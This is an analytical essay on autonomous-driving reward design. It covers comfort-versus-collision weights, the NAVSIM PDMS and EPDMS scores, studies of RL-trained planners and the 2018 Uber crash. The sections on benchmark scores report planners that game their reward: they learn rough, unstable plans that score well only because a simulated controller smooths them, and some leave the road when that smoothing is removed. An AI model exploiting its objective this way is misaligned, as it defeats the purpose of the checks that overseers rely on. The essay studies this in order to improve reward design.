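The argument that comfort is a true aim also depends on its weight being correct. One way to estimate that weight, as Knox and colleagues suggest, is to value every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. Suppose passengers would pay $10 to avoid one emergency stop. Braking is then worthwhile whenever it removes a risk of death greater than about one in a million. If a hard stop scores −1, a death should score about −1.2 million. With weights like these, comfort would almost never justify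 a collision that might kill someone. A collision penalty of 10 is far too small by this estimate, even if comfort is a true aim.

### Would a large collision penalty stop the car from driving?

One objection to a very large crash penalty is that the car may learn never to move. An agent crashes often early in training, so driving with its current policy may score worse than staying still. This worry is reasonable, because the legged robots trained with heavy effort penalties stood still.

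The intersection reward's collision penalty would have to rise from 10 to roughly 180,000 to make driving worthwhile only for a car at least as safe as the drunk teenager, who crashes about once every 2,000 km. With that penalty, a half-trained car that crashed once in 1,000 crossings would lose an average of about 180 per crossing, while a parked car would lose 1.

Knox and colleagues reply that a low penalty is the wrong remedy, because a penalty small enough to let a beginner practise is too small to train a skilled driver. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising a small collision penalty to its true value as the car improves, much as Hwangbo and colleagues gradually raised ANYmal's effort penalties.

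The reply is convincing in principle, but Knox and colleagues leave it to future work to show that cars can learn this way. Hwangbo and colleagues did not have to increase a collision penalty thousands of times over, and a penalty that large could make training unstable.

### Tuning the reward until the driving looks right

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They trained an agent, watched it drive, adjusted the reward and repeated this until they were satisfied.

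Tuning a reward by trial and error catches obvious faults, which may be why Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the papers. But a reward that works with one algorithm, set of roads and length of training may be overfitted to them and fail when any of these changes. Designers probably also train the final policy for longer than the policies they used for tuning, which gives it more time to learn to exploit a flaw. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports evidence of such overfitting from observing experts as they designed rewards.

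They also found that experts tend to judge how good each action is in each situation, although the algorithm maximises the total reward over many steps. Comfort terms are especially easy to misjudge because they look tiny at each step. Trial and error is also unlikely to reveal the mistake if the test drives contain few emergencies. The designer sees the ride get smoother as the comfort weight rises, but may never see the car fail to stop in an emergency.

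Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. Designers may tune shaping terms that they keep separate from the true reward, and they may change the true reward if watching the agent teaches them something about what they want. The second case would cover raising a collision penalty because people find the car's risks unacceptable, but not lowering it because the car won't learn.

### Have later rewards improved?

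A survey suggests that the basic approach had changed little by 2024. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) cite six papers that penalise high acceleration or deceleration, three that penalise jerk and nine that leave out comfort. Two papers penalise hard braking, and the reviewers warn that this penalty may conflict with safety.

Both of those papers add their terms together without weights, as do most of the papers in the review. An unweighted sum can still give safety priority, because the sizes of the terms act as weights. LeTS-Drive also uses an unweighted sum, but its penalty is at least 500 for a collision and 0.1 for a step of acceleration. Abouelazm and colleagues therefore go too far when they object that adding terms this way gives safety no priority over comfort or progress. A designer has to look at the numbers to know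 whether an unweighted sum is dangerous.

The review covers some of the same papers as Knox and colleagues, so it only partly measures later practice. No later survey seems to have repeated the comparison between a crash and a parked car on newer rewards, but the comparison is easy to apply to two 2025 rewards discussed earlier. The Think2Drive reward, as Jaeger and colleagues rebuilt it, gives 1 point per metre and subtracts 11 for a collision at 10 m/s. On a 1 km route, a car that crashes halfway has earned 500 points for distance alone, while a parked car with a target speed of 10 m/s loses a third of a point per step. The car that crashes scores higher, and the steering penalty is again not the cause.

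The self-play reward that gives 1 for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.75 for a collision passes the comparison, since a parked car scores 0. But its indifference point is 0.75/1.75, or about 43%, so a car that reaches its goal on just over 43% of drives and crashes on the rest still scores more on average by driving than by staying parked.

Abouelazm and colleagues criticise the eight checks for relying on manual work. They argue that driving is too complex for anyone to search for every loophole by hand, and suggest using software that generates dangerous scenes automatically. This criticism applies more to the search for loopholes than to the comparisons above, which take a few lines of arithmetic once the reward is known.

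Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the comparison of drives into a score between −1 and 1. A person ranks pairs of outcomes, and the designer counts how often the reward agrees:

(P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs ranked the same way, and Q is the number ranked in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y is the number that tie only for the person.

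In the earlier scene, stopping loses 1, coasting into the obstacle also loses 1, and braking lightly and hitting it at 48 km/h loses 0.85. A person would rank the stop first, the slower collision second and the faster coasting collision last. The reward ranks the two collisions in the same order, but it puts the slower collision above the stop and ties the stop with the faster collision. P, Q and X are therefore each 1, and the score is 0.

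In a study with 11 practitioners, which used a simple test problem rather than driving, access to this score raised the rate at which they chose rewards that trained good policies by 41%. A drawback for safety is that the score counts every pair equally. Ten drives make 45 pairs, and a reward that ranks 44 of them correctly scores 0.96, even if its one mistake is to rank a collision above a hard stop.

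Shi and Knox use comparisons to set the weights. They ask people to choose between two hypothetical outcomes, picking each pair so that the answer rules out about half of the remaining possible weights. If the unknown is how many hard stops are as bad as one collision, about 20 answers can narrow a million possible values to one. The method assumes that people answer consistently, which may be hard when the choice is between a collision and half a million hard stops.

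## What happens when a benchmark score that includes comfort becomes the reward?

Most of the rewards in the last section add their terms together, so enough progress can outweigh a crash. Many recent driving planners train on a benchmark score that multiplies its terms, so a collision sets the whole score to zero however smooth the drive was. Comfort can't make up for a collision that is certain, but it can still make up for some risk of one. No published study seems to show a planner colliding more because such a score weights comfort too heavily. Several planners have, however, learned to produce rougher plans, because a simulated controller smooths each plan before the comfort check and the check is too coarse to detect the difference.

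### How the score is put together

The Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDMS, comes from *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark made from recordings of real driving. In each scene a planner, the software that decides where the car should go, receives sensor data and the car's current motion, and outputs a path for the next four seconds. A simulated car follows the path while everyone else moves as they did in the recording. The score is

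PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C)/12

- NC (no collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
- DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road and 1 otherwise.
- EP (ego progress) runs from 0 to 1 and compares the distance covered with what a rule-based reference planner, PDM-Closed, could cover safely.
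- TTC (time-to-collision) is 0 if the car at any moment comes too close to hitting something, assuming that it holds its speed and heading, and 1 otherwise.
- C (comfort) is 1 if the drive stays within nuPlan's limits on acceleration, jerk and turning, and 0 otherwise.

| Plan | EP | TTC | C | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full marks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Brakes too hard for the comfort limits | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |
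| Smooth, but narrowly misses something | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Hits a static object, otherwise full marks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Stops hard and makes no progress | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Causes a collision with a road user | any | any | any | 0 |

The additive rewards lacked what the last row describes. The score ignores collisions while the car is stationary and some in which another vehicle hits it from behind, so braking hard in front of other traffic lowers a planner's score only a little.

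Comfort and progress together can, however, make up for a near miss. Comfort alone can't, because it has a weight of 2 and time-to-collision has 5. Suppose a car stops hard, fails the comfort check and makes 30% of the reference planner's progress. It scores 0.54, while a car that drives on smoothly and narrowly misses something scores 0.58. If the stop had passed the comfort check, it would have scored 0.71, more than the near miss. A smooth near miss outscores a hard stop that fails the comfort check whenever its progress score is more than 0.6 higher. If both cars pass the comfort check, the car with the near miss can at best tie.

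A car that stops where the reference planner also has to stop gets the full progress score, so the trade-off arises mainly in scenes where the car had a safe way forward and didn't take it.

A planner also has to choose an action before the outcome is certain. Suppose a pedestrian might step out, and a stop hard enough to be safe fails the comfort check but loses no progress. The stop scores 0.83. Driving on scores 1 if the pedestrian stays on the pavement and 0 if the car hits them, so it has the higher expected score whenever the risk of a collision is below one in six. If the stop also halves the progress score, that threshold rises to 37.5%, compared with 21% if the same stop passed the comfort check. Nobody would accept risks like these on a real road. Averaged over many scenes, the zero score for a collision works like a penalty of 1, which is six times the penalty for failing the comfort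 check, rather than an absolute ban.

Because hitting a static object earns a half score, a collision can also score higher than a hard stop with no progress, but only in unusual scenes. The hard stop scores 0.42. The collision would score 0.50, but it usually scores less because the scoring code also halves the colliding car's progress before comparing it with the reference planner's.

Training on PDMS can also make a planner temporarily less safe for reasons unrelated to comfort. In *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) took a planner that had learned to imitate human drivers and trained it further with PDMS as the reward. Progress rose quickly, but so did collisions and road departures, and PDMS fell below its starting value. Safety and PDMS began to recover only later in training. Because the planner's own reward fell, the fault was in the learning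 rather than the score. Ye and colleagues think progress was the easiest part to improve. It may also matter that every collision scores the same zero, which can give the learning algorithm little information to learn from, according to *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026).

### The extended score

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, describe a second version of the benchmark with an extended score, EPDMS. It adds driving direction and traffic lights to the factors that multiply the rest, and the weighted average becomes

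(5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC)/16

LK is lane keeping. HC, history comfort, applies the old comfort limits to the car's recent motion and its new plan combined, so it also covers the transition between them. EC, extended comfort, compares two successive plans where they overlap in time. The check fails if the plans typically differ by more than 0.7 m/s² in acceleration or 0.5 m/s³ in jerk, or by similarly small amounts in turning.

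Comfort now makes up a quarter of the weighted average instead of a sixth, so an agent can gain more reward by taking risks to keep the ride smooth. A smooth near miss needs a progress score only 0.2 higher to beat a hard stop that fails both comfort checks. In the pedestrian example, driving on is now the better choice whenever the collision risk is below one in four, up from one in six.

Extended comfort can penalize a planner for braking correctly in an emergency. If a pedestrian steps out and the planner switches from cruising to full braking, the new plan rightly differs from the old one by far more than 0.7 m/s². Cao and colleagues allow for this with a filter that ignores any failure the human driver also committed in the same scene, so the planner can brake hard without penalty if the human did. They acknowledge that the filter could also excuse real mistakes, because human drivers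 make them.

The planners with the highest overall scores often do badly on extended comfort, which evidently has too little weight to keep them from ranking high. On the benchmark's public leaderboard in March 2026, PDM-Closed came first with 56.6 out of 100 but passed the extended comfort check in only 36% of the real scenes. A planner that just keeps its speed and heading passed in 60% of them and came last of the eleven listed, with 11.4.

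Cao and colleagues found that EPDMS agrees well with results from a fuller simulation, with a correlation of 0.89 across 83 planners. They left extended comfort out of that comparison because the fuller simulator doesn't support it, so the result doesn't show whether extended comfort is a good check.

### Does adding comfort to the reward make the planner less safe?

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this directly in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*. Their planner, ZTRS, picks one of 16,384 stored paths in each scene. It learns from rewards based on EPDMS, without imitating human driving. They trained it on the safety parts of the score alone, then with progress added, then with comfort added as well. The figures are percentages.

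| Reward | No collision | Time-to-collision | Road-keeping | Progress | Extended comfort | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 98.6 | 96.3 | 99.3 | 63.3 | 24.5 | 72.0 |
| Safety and progress | 98.4 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 83.8 | 49.8 | 82.4 |
| Safety, progress and comfort | 97.8 | 97.0 | 99.4 | 84.1 | 77.2 | 85.3 |

Adding comfort raised the overall score by 2.9 points, but the collision score fell from 98.4 to 97.8. Its gap from a perfect 100 therefore grew by more than a third, from 1.6 to 2.2. Time-to-collision failures also rose, from 2.2% to 3.0%. Road-keeping improved slightly, as did lane keeping, which the table leaves out. Li and colleagues conclude that the full reward lets the planner put safety first while driving more smoothly, but the lower collision score weakens the claim about safety.

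The higher overall score isn't evidence of safer driving either. The improvement in the two comfort checks alone would add about 3.6 points, more than the whole gain, so the rest of the score must have fallen a little. This estimate is rough because the formula applies to one scene at a time, and *S2Planner* (2026) warns against using it on averages.

The loss of safety might be due to chance in training, since Li and colleagues seem to have trained ZTRS only once for each reward in this comparison. The choice of test scenes can't easily explain the 0.6-point drop in the collision score, because the test set has about 12,000 scenes. *NAVSIM* reports results for another planner trained three times with different random seeds. Its collision score varied by 0.3 points and its time-to-collision score by 1.4. The drop in time-to-collision for ZTRS is well within that range, but the drop in its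 collision score is twice as large as the variation in *NAVSIM*.

In another experiment, they tried to make successive plans more consistent by subtracting 0.2 from the reward, which is otherwise at most 1, whenever a plan failed the extended comfort check. This raised extended comfort from 53.8% to 77.2%, and the collision score rose slightly, from 97.5 to 97.8. If comfort rewards were steadily pushing the planner into collisions, a stronger one should have lowered the collision score. Comfort rewards may have made the planner slightly less safe, but the evidence for this is weak.

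Li and colleagues used the human filter when they evaluated ZTRS but not when they trained it, which would make such a drawback more likely. During training, a hard stop that failed a comfort check therefore lost reward even if the human driver in the recording had also stopped hard.

### Planners before and after training on the score

The broadest evidence comes from *When the Score Becomes the Target*, in which Zhu, Qu and colleagues compared published planners before and after optimisation against scores like these. The four planners in the table first learned to imitate human driving and were then trained with reinforcement learning. The reward was PDMS for NoRD and both sizes of ReCogDrive (2B and 8B). For Qwen-Drive, it was a PDMS variant with weights of 6, 4 and 2 for progress, time-to-collision and comfort, plus a reward for staying near the human driver's path. The extended comfort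 figures come from a separate test on 450 difficult scenes.

| Planner | PDMS before | PDMS after | Extended comfort before | Extended comfort after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.764 | 0.329 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 | 0.903 | 0.769 | 0.204 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.813 | 0.342 |
| NoRD | 0.738 | 0.846 | 0.604 | 0.653 |

PDMS rose for all four planners, but extended comfort fell sharply for three of them. In the separate test, those three planners' gains in road-keeping and progress roughly cancelled their losses, and their overall EPDMS didn't change by more than chance could explain. The fourth planner, NoRD, improved its EPDMS by 0.079.

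Ye and colleagues report a similar figure for ReCogDrive, which passed the extended comfort check 26.8% of the time on ordinary scenes, compared with 90.1% for human drivers. Successive plans from the trained planner often conflict, even when little in the scene has changed.

Zhu and colleagues give three reasons for the mismatch between score and behaviour: the score omits some behaviour, differences too small to cross a threshold don't affect it, and the simulated controller removes some roughness before scoring.

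### Behaviour that the score leaves out

PDMS gives no weight to driving on the correct side of the road. Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of paths that matched on everything the score counts, but one path in each pair ran against the traffic for an average of 8.8 metres. The average difference in PDMS was 0.00002. Compliance with the driving direction also fell slightly when ReCogDrive was trained on the score, from 0.980 to 0.967 for the 2B version.

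Extended comfort collapses partly for the same reason. PDMS scores each plan by itself, so it doesn't penalize a planner for changing its plan every half second. EPDMS fixes both omissions, although its extended comfort check has the drawback in emergencies described above.

### A comfort check that almost everything passes

The PDMS comfort check, mentioned earlier, failed in only 0.14% of evaluations. A failure removes at most a sixth of the score, so the check lowered the average score by no more than about 0.0002. Most planners stayed well within the limits. For the human drivers and two versions of the DiffusionDrive planner, the measurement closest to its limit in each scene averaged only about a third of that limit.

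A planner trained on PDMS loses nothing for discomfort until it crosses a limit, unlike the merging car with its jerk penalty. Planners hardly ever fail this comfort check, so it gives them almost no reason to drive more gently or to put comfort ahead of braking. These planners' reward measured comfort too coarsely rather than weighting it too heavily.

The coarseness also produces ties. The second version of DiffusionDrive chooses among 800 candidate plans, and in 274 of 450 scenes more than one candidate shared the highest PDMS. On average, about 147 candidates were tied. The tied plans' peak sideways acceleration ranged from about 1 to 6.3 m/s². The top of that range exceeds nuPlan's limit of 4.89, but the sideways check could never fail in this simulator. *CLOVER*, a planner by Ang, Yang and colleagues (2026), scored 94.5 out of 100 on PDMS, almost level with the human drivers' 94.8.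 Under EPDMS, it tended to jump between near-tied plans from one moment to the next. As an optional fix, the researchers favoured the candidates closest to the output of a second planner that had only imitated humans.

Some increases in jerk that stay below the threshold are too small to worry about. Plan-R1, another planner in the study, was trained on a score with a similar pass-or-fail comfort term. Its average peak jerk along the road rose from 0.77 to 0.90 m/s³ in one kind of simulated traffic and from 0.85 to 1.05 m/s³ in another. Few passengers would mind, as nuPlan's limit is 4.13 m/s³. Over the same training, the planner left the road less often.

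The low failure rate also depends on how the planners were trained. *NAVSIM* reports near-perfect comfort scores for all the planners it tested, and suggests that those trained on human driving learned its smoothness. When ZTRS was trained on safety alone, without human driving to imitate, it failed the history comfort check in about 20% of scenes.

### Smoothing before scoring

A planner outputs a list of positions, which the simulated car can't always reach exactly. A controller called a linear quadratic regulator (LQR) chooses the steering and acceleration that keep the car close to the plan, and a simple model of a car's motion computes where the car goes. PDMS then scores the resulting drive rather than the plan.

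Reinforcement learning widened the gap between the planned motion and the simulated car's motion. The average peak acceleration in ReCogDrive-2B's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², while the simulated car's rose only from 0.88 to 1.20. After training, peak braking averaged 1.88 m/s² in Qwen-Drive's plans and 0.53 in the simulated car. For human drivers, both figures were 0.43.

Zhu and colleagues smoothed the plans after training and scored them again to see how much the score depends on roughness. Smoothing the positions in DiffusionDrive's plans removed at least 70% of the wobble in their direction but changed PDMS by less than 0.01. Smoothing the speeds in Qwen-Drive's plans cut the largest planned speed change from 2.46 to 1.31 m/s² and changed PDMS by 0.0002. Rough and smooth plans scored practically the same, so the reward did not push the planners toward smooth ones.

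A finer comfort score doesn't solve this by itself. Zhu and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail check with three continuous measures that reward motion further inside the limits. The second version of DiffusionDrive still scored higher than the first under all three, despite its rougher plans. Under the strictest measure, it kept 65% of its lead on one set of scenes and 75% on another. All three measures assessed the motion after the controller had smoothed it and removed much of the difference in roughness between the two versions.

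### What happens without the smoothing

Rough plans might not matter if the car always has a controller to smooth them. Zhu and colleagues tested how much the planners depended on the controller in 288 simulated scenes, chosen because an earlier planner had failed in them. The planner made a new plan every half second from the car's current position. In one condition, the LQR controller followed each plan. In the other, called playback, the simulator moved the car exactly to the position and speed that the plan gave for half a second later.

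| Planner | Change in PDMS after training, with controller | Change in PDMS after training, with playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.186 | +0.156 |

Reinforcement learning cut Qwen-Drive's road departures from 66 to 27 with the controller, but with playback it raised them from 26 to 111, or 39% of the scenes. The comfort check still passed about 97% of Qwen-Drive's playback drives, so it missed most of the departures.

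Most of Qwen-Drive's individual plans look harmless. In an earlier set of playback runs, 83% of the trained planner's plans had the car slowing down between half a second and one second ahead. But each new plan tended to start faster than the previous plan had predicted for that moment, by 2.2 m/s on average. Playback took the car's speed from the start of each plan, so the car sped up with each new plan and never reached the part where it would slow down. All seven new plans raised the speed this way in 196 of 287 scenes, compared with one scene before reinforcement learning. In one example, the car went from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s within four seconds and left the road.

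The problem builds up over repeated planning. When Zhu and colleagues kept Qwen-Drive's first plan fixed for the whole drive, switching from the controller to playback changed the trained planner's score by only 0.005. A benchmark that scores one four-second plan per scene, as PDMS does, would therefore not detect the problem.

These results don't mean that the trained planners would leave the road in a real car. Playback is in some ways the less realistic condition, because a real car has a controller and can't jump to an exact position and speed. Zhu and colleagues also point out that a benchmark isn't flawed just because its controller makes a planner work well, and they haven't shown that the smoothing caused the planners to learn rough plans. But a real car's controller will differ from the benchmark's. Smoothing can keep an unsafe plan from lowering the score, and a planner that has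 learned to rely on smoothing may fail when the controller follows its plans more closely.

### Why did NoRD improve?

Optimising the score doesn't have to make driving rougher. NoRD trained on the same PDMS reward as ReCogDrive, but its plans became smoother, it kept to the correct side of the road more often, and its gains held with and without the controller.

NoRD started from a much lower score, 0.738, so it had more ordinary mistakes to correct. The share of scenes in which it neither caused a serious collision nor left the road rose from 82% to 92%, while its average planned speed fell slightly. The other planners, with fewer such mistakes left, perhaps had more to gain from unusual plans.

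It also chooses from a fixed set of paths taken from human driving, so it can't output a path with wobbles that no human driver would produce. Zhu and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation but haven't tested it. Results from ZTRS suggest that it can't be the whole explanation, because ZTRS also chooses from stored paths based on real driving, and without a comfort reward it passed the extended comfort check less than half the time. A fixed set of paths keeps each plan smooth, but the planner can still switch to a very different path half a second later.

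## What part did limits on abrupt braking play in the 2018 Uber crash?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 test car running self-driving software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software limited how hard and how suddenly the car could brake, and when it detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, its emergency rules held back braking. This almost certainly made the impact worse. But engineers wrote these rules by hand, so the crash isn't an example of a learned reward going wrong. The rules also mattered only because the software and the human operator had both failed to react earlier.

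The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Its final report is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and its *Vehicle Automation Report* covers the software in more detail.

### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph (20 m/s) when its radar first detected the woman.

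| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so the car plans to steer around it |
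| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, too late to steer around it |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |

The software never classified the victim as a pedestrian. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was walking across the road. Its designers also hadn't accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

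The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up again about 1 second before it. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

### One second without braking

In normal driving, the software adjusted speed and steering gradually to keep the car's movement smooth. It defined an emergency as any situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or jerk above 5 m/s³. When it detected an emergency, it held back any planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this action suppression. The operator could take over during that second, but the software did not alert her when the suppression began.

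If the hazard was still there afterwards, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed when that would prevent the collision. When it would not, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

The first option would hardly ever apply to a real obstacle that stays in the way, because a car that can't stop within the limits at the start of that one second is even closer to the obstacle at the end of it. The system could apply maximum braking only if the obstacle moved, the car slowed for some other reason, or the first estimate was wrong.

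This makes the car's behaviour change abruptly at a certain distance. If braking builds up at 5 m/s³ to a maximum of 7 m/s², a car needs about 42 metres to stop from 20 m/s. It would therefore stop for a stationary obstacle that it recognised 45 metres ahead. If it recognised the obstacle at 40 metres, it would cover half the distance without braking, then slow gradually and hit it. The comfort penalties in earlier sections also discourage braking most when it is most urgent. A large enough collision penalty can outweigh them, but Uber's rule had no such trade-off.

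A learned policy could still behave like Uber's second option. If a reward subtracts the same amount for a collision at any speed, braking before an unavoidable collision only adds a comfort penalty.

### What the jerk limit cost

The car's jerk limit was strict relative to its braking limit. Braking at 7 m/s² is well beyond what nuPlan counts as comfortable, but a jerk of 5 m/s³ is only slightly above nuPlan's limit of 4.13. At that jerk, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the car had only 1.2 seconds left, so it could not have reached its braking limit before the impact even without suppression.

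With immediate braking, the car would have lost ½ × 5 × 1.2², or 3.6 m/s, in those 1.2 seconds. After the crash, Uber raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. At that limit, braking reaches 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds, and the car would lose about 7.2 m/s in the same 1.2 seconds.

These figures leave out the extra time a braking car has to slow down because it reaches the pedestrian slightly later. The last column of the table includes this effect. It assumes that the car was travelling at 19.3 m/s and was 22.3 metres from the point of impact, as the recorded speeds imply, and that the brakes responded exactly as commanded.

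| Braking in the last 1.2 seconds | Speed lost in 1.2 seconds | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 1.9 m/s | 17.4 m/s (39 mph) |
| Up to 7 m/s², jerk up to 5 m/s³ | 3.6 m/s | 15.5 m/s (35 mph) |
| Up to 7 m/s², jerk up to 20 m/s³ | 7.2 m/s | 10.4 m/s (23 mph) |
| Up to 9 m/s², jerk up to 20 m/s³ | 8.8 m/s | 7.0 m/s (16 mph) |

Little or none of the recorded 1.9 m/s drop in speed was a response to the pedestrian. The car was already slowing for a planned right turn, and the data don't show whether the emergency slowdown began before the operator took the wheel.

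Removing the suppression while keeping the old jerk limit would have lowered the impact speed by only about 2 m/s. Raising the jerk limit as well would have lowered it by another 5 m/s, and the car would have hit with a little over a third of its actual impact energy. The last row uses roughly the 0.92 g of braking that local police measured for this car on this road.

Volvo's simulations also suggest that late braking could have made a large difference. The XC90 came with an automatic emergency braking system, but Uber's software switched it off in self-driving mode. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's path and walking speed, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's system began braking 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. It avoided the collision in 17 variations, because the slower car gave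 her time to walk clear, and in the other three the impact speed was below 10 mph. Uber's software switched the system off because Uber and Volvo were concerned that the two sets of radars would interfere with each other and that the brakes might receive conflicting commands, not because of comfort.

### Other causes

If the software had predicted the woman's path correctly, the braking limits would not have mattered. Even under those limits, the car could have stopped if it had begun braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had classified her as a bicycle but predicted that the bicycle would stay in the next lane.

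The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators as contributing factors. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one about five months before the crash. The NTSB also cited the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

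The investigators did not name the braking rules in the probable cause. They accepted that pausing a planned manoeuvre may be reasonable in a system still under development, since false alarms are expected. But they criticised combining that pause with a rule against braking hard when a crash was unavoidable, because together the two removed a layer of protection.

Uber said it used action suppression because it was worried that the software would detect hazards that weren't there and respond with extreme manoeuvres. The NTSB doesn't explain how Uber chose the limits of 7 m/s² and 5 m/s³, so it is unclear how much passenger comfort influenced them. Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017, four months before the crash.

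### What Uber changed

By the time Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it had removed action suppression, so the software could brake hard even if this would only make a collision less severe. Uber had also raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. It now left Volvo's emergency braking on, having moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on which system's braking commands should take priority. The software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Each car again carried two operators.

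Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a later version of the software. This version classified the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact. From that distance, braking at a steady 2.5 m/s² is enough to stop the car, and that is within nuPlan's comfort limits. In this case, better prediction would have made the stop both safe and comfortable.

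The NTSB also asked whether removing the suppression had led to more false alarms. Uber reported no increase in false alarms or in the hard braking they caused. But it was now testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so this is weak evidence about driving at 45 mph. Other changes Uber made at the same time, such as the better path prediction, may also have kept false alarms down.

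### Needless braking can cause crashes too

Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of these, another vehicle rear-ended the Uber car. The NTSB doesn't say how many of the 25 followed hard braking, or whether any of that braking was unnecessary.

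Later investigations by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, provide more direct evidence. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the closing summary of its investigation into the robotaxi company Cruise, covers 7,632 hard-braking events, which include all braking above certain thresholds, whether or not it was appropriate. NHTSA found that Cruise cars had contributed to 10 crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. Cruise recalled its software. One cause of the unexpected braking was that the software mispredicted the movements of road users following close behind.

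The investigation of Zoox, another robotaxi company, ended in a similar way. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), Zoox cars contributed to four collisions involving vulnerable road users, three of which caused injuries. In its recall notice, Zoox said its software may have "reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard".

Needless braking can also hurt people inside the car. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* summarises a TechCrunch review of workplace-safety records. A company that employs test drivers for Waymo reported 11 injuries in 2025, mostly from aggressive braking. In at least two cases the car had braked for no clear reason.

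Some unexpected braking is less harmful. In June 2026, NHTSA closed a four-year investigation of "phantom braking" in 695,000 Teslas without finding any collisions. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes typical complaints of a car losing 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds on a fast road. Losing 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 m/s², less than half that of an emergency stop. Drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator. NHTSA judged the demonstrated hazard low but noted that closing the case doesn't rule out a defect.

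Automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars involves the same trade-off. When NHTSA upgraded an investigation of two Honda models in 2024, it had received 1,294 complaints of needless braking and counted 47 possibly related crashes. On 24 November 2026, the agency proposed a two-year delay to a rule that requires emergency braking to work at higher speeds and in the dark, which would move the deadline for major carmakers to September 2031. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency explains that current systems still have difficulty avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, and asks for data on false alarms and the risks of unexpected braking.

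Smoothness can therefore be a safety measure as well as a comfort. For an uncertain alarm, braking hard reduces the expected harm if

p · H > (1 − p) · q · h

where p is the probability that the alarm is real, H is the harm that braking would prevent, q is the probability that a needless stop causes a crash and h is the harm from that crash.

The Cruise figures of ten crashes in 7,632 hard-braking events put q at roughly one in 760. If the two kinds of crash were equally harmful, braking would be worthwhile whenever more than about one alarm in 760 was real. Hitting a pedestrian at 39 mph is usually much worse than being hit from behind, which lowers the threshold. But some of Cruise's events were necessary stops or milder than a full emergency stop, and needless braking may be more dangerous on a faster road. Even if q were ten times higher, the threshold would be only about one in 77.

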